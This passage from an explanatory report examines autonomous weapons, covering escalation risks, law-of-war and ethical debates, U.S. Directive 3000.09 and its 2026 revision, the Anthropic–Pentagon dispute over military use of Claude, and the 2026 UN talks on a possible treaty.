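An effective missile defence can also give leaders time. If interceptors destroy an incoming missile before it kills anyone, a government can investigate before it retaliates. Horowitz adds that AI might give leaders more time to think by detecting launches sooner. But such software would have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it on simulations, which are incomplete.

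In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Faster detection would have helped him only if he had used the extra time to check. Horowitz argues that countries confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to automate in dangerous ways, because they can wait for better information.

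### No known case so far

No war is known to have widened because autonomous weapons reacted to each other. This record is most reassuring for weapons that only intercept, because ships and bases have had automatic defences for decades and their known mistakes have not set off a chain of automatic attacks.

The record provides much less evidence about weapons that automatically strike ships or launchers, because there are few known cases of opposing forces using them against each other. Even if two such forces had faced each other in ten independent crises without a disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as 26% per crisis, according to the formula for failure-free tests. If there have been no such crises, the formula sets no limit on the rate.

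The war in Ukraine is a poor test of whether faster automated responses could widen a war, because the two armies were already fighting on a large scale before they used drones that may choose their own targets. An extra strike there could easily go unnoticed. Even if an automatic exchange did widen a war, outsiders might not find out, because they would need both sides' firing records to tell the exchange from a deliberate attack.

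Caution may also help explain the lack of cases in which automated responses widened a war. The Belfer Center expects senior American officials to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. If governments have avoided the most dangerous uses, the record can't show what would happen if they allowed those uses.

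## The legal and moral arguments about removing the human decision

Better software might not resolve some of the objections that lawyers and philosophers have raised to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether the law of war requires a person to judge each target, who should take the blame for a machine's mistake, and whether it is wrong in itself for software to choose a person to kill. Some engineers argue that machines would do less harm than frightened or angry soldiers.

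How convincing these arguments are depends on the weapon. A gun on a warship in the open ocean that fires automatically at incoming missiles while an officer watches is a different case from a drone that a commander sends over a town for an hour, without a radio link, to find and attack enemy soldiers.

### Judging an attack before the target is known

The law of war has three main requirements for an attack:

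- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or at soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

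Critics say that only a person who understands the situation can meet these requirements. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from an army base. He becomes a lawful target only if he is taking them to help the enemy, and a camera can't show why he is taking them. The military advantage of an attack also changes with events. Destroying a bridge may help a lot just before enemy tanks cross it and very little afterwards.

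Supporters reply that people can make these judgments when they choose the type of target, the area and the time. An artillery officer who orders fire on a trench also has to predict who will be in it when the shells land. The ICRC accepts that a person always decides to launch the weapon. But because that person doesn't know what will trigger each strike, the ICRC says they must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful.

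The ship's captain can come close to this. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, says in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026) that the risk to civilians is limited on the high seas because missiles have an identifiable signature. The captain mainly has to rule out stray aircraft and other ships.

The commander in the town would have to predict what hundreds of people will do over the next hour. An enemy soldier might be alone at noon, standing in a bread queue at 12:20 and surrendering at 12:40. Limiting the drone to five minutes over a trench outside the town would make the prediction much easier, but the drone could then not be used in the town.

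Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a single attack. Suppose the drone strikes ten times. Nine strikes kill three soldiers each and no civilians, while the tenth kills one soldier and six civilians. Together they kill 28 soldiers and six civilians. The law sets no acceptable ratio of civilian to military deaths, but the tenth strike is much harder to justify on its own than all ten are together. The ICRC would judge each strike separately unless they all served one objective, such as disabling an air-defence network.

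The duty to take precautions may also affect the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that a commander can't excuse a failure to stop an attack by saying the weapon was too fast if a slower one was feasible. The ship's captain may have no slower weapon that would stop the missile in time. The commander in the town could perhaps use a piloted drone, whose pilot might see the soldier surrender. If the enemy is jamming radio links, the army could argue that a piloted drone isn't feasible, though it might still be able to wait or use one controlled through an optical fibre.

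According to the ICRC, government experts at the UN talks agreed in 2023 that complying with these principles requires control over autonomous weapons. States still disagree about what limits this implies.

### Who is to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an army may fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that when a truly autonomous weapon kills, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmer may have warned the army that the system could make mistakes, and can't control what it chooses to do. The commander sent the machine but did not choose the person it killed. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

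His critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they don't control the outcome. For example, someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame if it bites a child, even though the dog chose which child. Suppose tests show that 5% of the people a drone attacks are civilians, and a commander expects it to make 40 attacks. The commander should expect about two attacks on civilians:

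40 × 0.05 = 2

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The commander can't know who will die, but could hardly call the death unforeseeable. Designers could also be to blame if they hid a fault. A state is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces.

Sparrow's argument is more persuasive when nobody could have known the risk. If the tests found no errors in towns and the drone then attacked a crowd because of an unusual shadow, the programmer and the commander might both have taken reasonable care. A court might then convict nobody, even if a soldier who deliberately attacked the crowd would go to prison. Campaigners fear this responsibility gap. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) adds that legal and moral responsibility may not coincide.

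But people can also escape blame for decisions they make themselves. For example, the public still doesn't know who made the final decision in the Minab school strike. A human decision makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but an army still has to investigate and publish what it finds.

On the warship, responsibility is fairly easy to trace. If the captain leaves the gun in automatic mode under an airline route and it shoots down an airliner, investigators can ask the captain why. In the town, the commander could blame the software, and its makers could reply that they never meant it for towns. An army could prevent some of this blame-shifting by naming in advance the person responsible for each use of the weapon and recording what that person knew about its error rate.

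### Dignity, mines and bombardment

Some people would object to the drone even if it killed only lawful targets. The ICRC says that respect for human dignity requires a person to deliberate before deciding to kill someone, and it calls killing without this deliberation "death by algorithm". Gisel told AFP that weapons which target people reduce them to data. A person can also hold fire when killing would be lawful, perhaps because the enemy soldier is very young or is carrying a wounded friend.

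*A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (2020) describes a stronger version of this view, in which autonomous weapons are evil in themselves because they remove the only true moral agent from the decision. On that view, no improvement in accuracy would make them acceptable.

The usual reply is that war already kills people without anyone thinking about them as individuals. An artillery crew may fire at coordinates 20 kilometres away and never see the people it kills. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Neither way of killing seems more respectful of the victims than an autonomous drone strike, and killing out of hatred may be less so.

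Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so mines are a poor example of what is acceptable. But states banned them mainly because they kill civilians and soldiers alike, not because they insult the dead. Artillery is harder for these defenders to dismiss because it is lawful. They could say that the artillery officer has judged a particular attack at a particular time. However, the commander in the town has also judged an attack, though a less specific one. The difference seems to be one of degree, unless it is especially wrong for software to compare individual people with a profile and choose among them.

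The dignity argument barely applies to a gun that fires at missiles, because a missile has nobody on board, but it would apply if the gun fired at a crewed aircraft. It applies fully to the drone in the town. No experiment could show whether the argument is right, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that only the number of wrongful deaths matters.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could save lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it was sure of its target. It wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would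 block any shot that broke the rules.

In the town, a soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A drone could fly closer to look, and if the man had a gun, its owner would lose only the drone. But this benefit depends on how people program the drone. An army that wanted more hits could program it to attack at the first sign of a weapon. The governor also couldn't protect a child the camera had missed.

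The ICRC rejects the comparison between machines and soldiers. It proposes comparing people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they don't specifically choose. This comparison is fairer because people decide where and when to launch in both cases. An angry commander can still send a drone into a crowded street, even though the drone feels no anger.

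But the ICRC goes further and says that autonomous weapons make attacks less precise because the user knows less about the target. That doesn't follow, because a drone might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, even if nobody knew beforehand whom it would hit. Only evidence can settle which kills fewer, and no published trials compare the two in a real or realistic town.

Such a trial would have to count attacks as well as the errors in each one. Suppose piloted drones make 100 attacks and hit civilians in 10% of them, while autonomous drones make 300 attacks, because they need no pilots, and hit civilians in only 5% of them. The number of attacks that hit civilians would rise from 10 to 15.

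The ICRC's *UN Security Council* gives historical reasons to doubt claims that new weapons are more humane. Promoters presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said in November 2026 that wars fought with the newest technology had led to indiscriminate destruction, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026). These examples justify doubt, but they don't show that the technology caused the destruction. Leaders willing to destroy cities might have done so with older weapons.

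The automatic gun has a much better claim to save lives, because it can protect a whole crew while putting few civilians at risk. But it does this by being fast, so we can't infer from its record whether a lack of fear or anger would make a drone safer for people in a town.

### David Omand's change of mind

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used to think that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law in ground fighting. In 2014 he chaired a drone commission whose members included retired air force officers, ethicists and engineers. It concluded that programmers could not make such weapons distinguish civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. In June 2026 he said that advances in AI had changed his mind, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*.

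Omand now thinks it "should be possible to train an AI to act ethically". He doesn't claim that a machine can be a moral agent. He wants commanders to assign weights to considerations such as military effect and civilian harm, which the software would then apply. In a very simplified version, the software would fire only if:

p × M > w × C

Here p is the probability that the target is genuine, M is its military value, C is the expected number of civilian deaths and w is the weight the commander gives to each death. Suppose p is 0.9, M is 10, w is 12 and the software estimates C at 0.5. The left side, pM, is 9 and the right side, wC, is 6, so the drone fires. If the software had detected two more people in a doorway and estimated C at 2, the right side would have been 24 and the drone would have held fire.

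Omand's strongest point is that the software could log these numbers. If the drone killed the people in the doorway, investigators might find from the log that the commander had given civilian lives a high weight but the camera had missed them. If they instead found that the software had detected the people and the commander had set w at 3, the right side would have been 6, and the commander would be to blame. Soldiers who decide in three seconds under fire leave no such record. Omand therefore answers Sparrow that the commander who set the weights is accountable.

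The log would not make the estimates accurate, though. Someone would also have to give a bridge or a soldier a military value and update it as the battle changed. The ICRC says judgments about whether a person is protected from attack "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". Omand, an experienced official, has changed his mind and now expects AI to make fewer errors than people under pressure, but he gives no test results to support this forecast.

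Omand also argues that European armies can't be expected to do without autonomous weapons when Russia and China have them, and that a treaty banning them is unrealistic. He imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. This is a good argument for automatic defence, but automatic defence is difficult to use in the strait, where the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655. Omand accepts that a crowded city demands far more ethical understanding than a minefield at sea, so the warship example doesn't settle whether the drone in the town should fire without a human decision.

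### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander who doesn't know what will set off a weapon can't aim it at a specific target, which the ICRC compares to firing blind. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so this ban would mostly clarify which autonomous weapons fall under that rule. The ICRC is especially worried about software that keeps learning after activation and swarms that behave in ways their designers didn't foresee.

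It is less clear how the ban would apply to a neural network that stays fixed during use. Engineers might know from thousands of trials that it wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, but be unable to explain why it flagged a particular one. If "explained" means giving a reason for every output, the ban could cover most AI target recognition. If it means knowing what the sensors respond to and how often the system fails, a well-tested weapon might pass. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, which is compatible with the second reading.

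The other ban would cover weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's legal reason is that a person can become protected within seconds, in ways that no general profile can capture. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender, and Canada and the United States as a request to talk. A swarm that couldn't recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law separately forbids fighting on the basis that no one will be left alive. The ICRC adds the dignity argument as an ethical reason.

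Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and tanks, and only where no civilians are present. Users would have to limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks. As far as feasible, someone would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. The ship's gun meets these limits in the open ocean, but not in a busy strait. The drone that hunts soldiers falls under the ban. Even if its users limited it to tanks, they couldn't send it into an inhabited town.

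This proposal makes an awkward distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. In an empty desert, an autonomous drone would be allowed to attack a tank and kill its crew of four, but not to target a soldier walking alone. The legal argument partly supports this distinction, since a tank is easier to recognise and usually remains a military target. The dignity argument supports it less, because the tank's crew also die without anyone having chosen them individually. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, though it considers them most acute when people are the target.

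The line between weapons used against people and those used against objects has precedents. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and agreed in 1997 to ban those triggered by a person, while mines aimed at vehicles stayed lawful. They also banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, but still developed lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC considers early bans the most successful, because armies find it harder to give up a weapon they already rely on. It admits that some military powers have kept anti-personnel mines because they won't give them up before their potential adversaries do.

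According to the ICRC, armies do not yet use autonomous weapons to target people, apart from mines. If that is right, states could still ban this use before it begins, as they did with blinding lasers. But if the unconfirmed report of the test near Chasiv Yar is true, drones have already hunted and killed soldiers without human approval, and supporters of a ban would have to persuade at least one army to give up a weapon it has tried.

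## The rules states and companies have set

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war covers them, as it covers every weapon, and some governments have added policies for their own forces. At least one AI company, Anthropic, has also tried to limit military uses of its software.

Bans like the two the ICRC proposes would bind only states that accepted them in a treaty. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, states agreed to spend another two years writing rules but did not decide whether those rules would be binding.

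### How Directive 3000.09 works

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets the American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", according to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. A weapon that attacks without a person's approval can meet that aim, as long as it attacks the targets its commander intended.

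The directive defines weapons that attack without further human action and sets out how officials can approve them. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does. For example, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Every weapon it covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this before they turn the weapon on, by choosing what it may attack, where and for how long, so nobody has to approve each attack.

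Some weapons also need a senior review, in which three of the Pentagon's highest officials must agree. Whether a weapon needs one depends on how its users intend to use it.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an extra mode in which it selects tanks itself | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
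| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an officer can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| Supervised gun at a base that fires at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Jammer that cuts a drone's radio link without approval | No | Non-lethal and does no physical damage |

The exemption for supervised defences applies only if an operator can stop the weapon and its targets are objects. The weapon must also provide local defence of a ship, vehicle or base with people in it, against attacks too urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

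These conditions fit Phalanx and Patriot well when they fire at missiles. They fit Golden Dome less clearly, because a shield for a whole country may not count as "local defense". If its operators set it to fire with nobody able to intervene, the exemption would not apply.

A weapon that does need review is reviewed twice, once before full development begins and again before soldiers receive it. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the test plans. They ask whether the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intends, and whether the design accounts for risks to bystanders. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials check that the tests are complete, the operators are trained, the weapon has had a legal review,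 and there is a way to monitor it in use. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This requirement could catch one of the main dangers in target recognition. A drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need a new approval before the armed forces used it in a town, but someone would first have to decide that the change was substantial.

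Human Rights Watch objects that the directive leaves unclear what level of human judgment is appropriate and who decides. The procedure partly settles who decides. The three reviewers do so for the weapons they review, and lower-ranking officials do so for exempt weapons under ordinary purchasing rules.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply. Congress addressed these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, whose full title begins "Notification of waivers".

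Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo review, according to Human Rights Watch. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had classed every candidate as exempt. The directive requires them to record why a weapon is exempt, but not to publish the record. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about later reviews, the Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon.

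The directive is also only one department's policy. It doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The overdue revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not released a new text by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the revision internally. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one publicly available, so the public cannot yet tell what the revision changes.

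The memo gives only general instructions for the new text. AI systems must respect the chain of command, and the update must fit a wider policy of faster adoption that includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could cite that phrase to weaken the senior review. But the policy also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, and an official could cite those provisions to keep the review.

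A week after the memo, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz, Horowitz was less worried. He thought an update made sense given how fast the technology was changing, and saw more continuity than change in the memo overall. He used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, so he knows the procedure well but may also be more inclined to trust it. He still doubted that the administration would apply the memo's language on accountability, and pointed out that everything depended on a text nobody had seen.

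The revision could also cover AI that plans an operation instead of steering a weapon. The company Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security notes that it is unclear which of the directive's categories this would fall under. If one program chose the targets and sent them to ten simple drones, each drone might appear to meet the definition of semi-autonomous even though no person had selected a target. The definition should exclude that case, because the "operator" who selects a target must be a person, and the Pentagon could make this explicit.

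### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Led by a four-star officer, it is meant to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. A memo of 30 November gives the team until 7 January 2027 to send the president a nominee for commander, and until 1 October 2027 to have the command partly working (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

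The command is still a plan. The president can create it under existing law if he tells Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The November memo suggests that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass that legislation.

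The memo defines the command's mission as supplying large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", which can include drones that a pilot flies by radio. The command's name does not by itself mean that the United States has decided to let machines choose targets. The published plans do not remove the senior review for weapons that select their own targets.

The command could still affect safety through testing. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the armed forces buy in large numbers (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). They also promised not to declare a system ready on paper. Such testing would quickly show whether a drone survives jamming and hits what soldiers aim at. It might not reveal mistaken attacks, which may leave no record.

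A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests. The command would test weapons it also supplies, while the Pentagon's independent test office has fewer people to check the results.

### Britain, France and other countries

Britain said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording. In 2026 British officials were considering whether to end the rule that people must always choose the targets. One official defended the change by pointing to Britain's adversaries.

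That argument hardly applies to attacks on a town, because an enemy's disregard for civilians doesn't make a British drone any better at recognising them. In an October 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI weapons, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control their use. But a treaty could do that in many ways, so the poll doesn't show that 94% want a person to choose every target.

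France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons. In a 2021 opinion, the French defence ministry's ethics committee said France should renounce lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation and attack without a commander's assessment of the situation. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, to which commanders can delegate some decisions, including identifying targets and opening fire, within limits they have set.

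A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles is therefore autonomous under the American definition but only partially autonomous under the French one. France can reject "fully autonomous weapons" and still use some weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous.

China proposed an even narrower definition at the UN talks in 2018. A system would count as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it had several features together, including that nobody could stop it once it started and that it could expand its own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict China. The ban would not cover a drone that hunted soldiers for an hour if its operator could call it back.

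Less is publicly known about how Russian, Chinese and Israeli forces approve their weapons. Russia and Israel both oppose binding international rules, and Russia's V2U drones may already select their own targets. An official policy is weak evidence of what an army does, especially during a war. Ukraine, for example, says it doesn't field weapons that select their own targets, but has reportedly tested them.

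### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may restrict an army's use of a company's AI. Anthropic's contract barred using its model, Claude, in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon demanded to use it for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems, and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen and Horowitz describe.

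Anthropic argued mainly that frontier AI was not reliable enough for weapons, and a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than a customer does. The limit would also have been stricter than American policy, because autonomous weapons can be lawful and Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve them. "All lawful purposes" would therefore include using Claude in a drone that selects its own targets, provided the drone passed its reviews.

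The government argues that the elected president should direct the armed forces, not the unelected managers of an AI company. It also argues that soldiers could be in danger if a supplier withdrew a tool they relied on in the middle of a battle. In the June memo, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly alter it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

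These arguments are partly about different questions. A company can agree in advance that its software won't run a weapon, and still have no way to switch the software off later. The memo's ban on remote shut-offs would deal with the danger to soldiers in battle, but it doesn't settle whether a company may refuse certain uses when it signs the contract. Companies in other industries routinely decline work, and the government can usually buy from someone else.

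The practical effect of the limit on weapons is uncertain. The Pentagon says its AI did not select or strike targets autonomously, so the limit may not have blocked anything the armed forces were doing at the time, including their use of Claude in the Iran war. If a rival company accepts the Pentagon's terms, the armed forces can build the same weapon with that company's model.

Nguyen and Horowitz also see costs for the government. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, says the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He thinks Congress should write them into law, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons. That would answer the objection that a private company was making policy,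 and it would prevent a future defence secretary from removing the limits with a memo.

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation in court. By late October 2026 it had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to rehear its case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. A company normally asks for this after a smaller panel of judges has ruled against it on at least one point. The case is about the designation, so even if Anthropic wins, the ruling might not settle whether companies can limit military uses of their AI.

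### What states wanted from the UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003, on unexploded munitions left after wars.

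A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons for about a decade. In September 2026 it reached consensus on the elements of a possible international agreement, but not on its legal nature (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Leaving that open probably made consensus easier, because a government that opposes a treaty can accept a text that might become voluntary guidance.

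The CCW's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November was to make the next decision. Before it met, governments and campaigners had asked for very different things. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes many of them.

| Who | What they wanted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding protocol | One year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol after 25 days of negotiations | 2027 |
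| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees | A draft protocol after 30 days of negotiations | 2028 |
| United States and Russia | Discussions leading to voluntary guidelines | None |

As a compromise, Schialer's proposal gave the talks an extra year, but it still aimed at a binding text. The United States and Russia objected to that aim, so the extra year could not win them over.

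On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

The vote could not force the CCW to act. It also doesn't show that 163 countries want a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. During the conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted fewer supporters of a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some of the other countries may prefer voluntary rules, and some may not have taken a position.

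### What consensus allowed

At a conference that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

Supporters of a treaty got a deadline and a commitment to produce a text, but no commitment to make it binding. The United States and Russia had preferred open-ended discussions. Both countries and Israel had opposed negotiating binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and because decisions required consensus, any one of them could block such negotiations.

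The around 100 countries that supported binding rules could probably have won a vote if most of them were parties to the convention. This assumes that a two-thirds majority would be enough, which is 86 votes if all 128 parties took part.

But a majority could not have made the United States or Russia join the resulting protocol, since a protocol binds only the countries that accept it. In the 1990s, states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated a separate treaty outside the CCW, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same and get a stricter text sooner, but without several of the countries most likely to use the weapons. If they stay in the CCW, they may get a weaker text that those countries accept.

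Officials judged the result differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But she was disappointed that arguments over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how well countries follow the convention's existing rules. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

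The experts could finish a detailed text by 2028 and still not agree on whether it should be legally binding. Any of the countries that opposed a treaty in November could then block a binding protocol, even if it had helped write the text.
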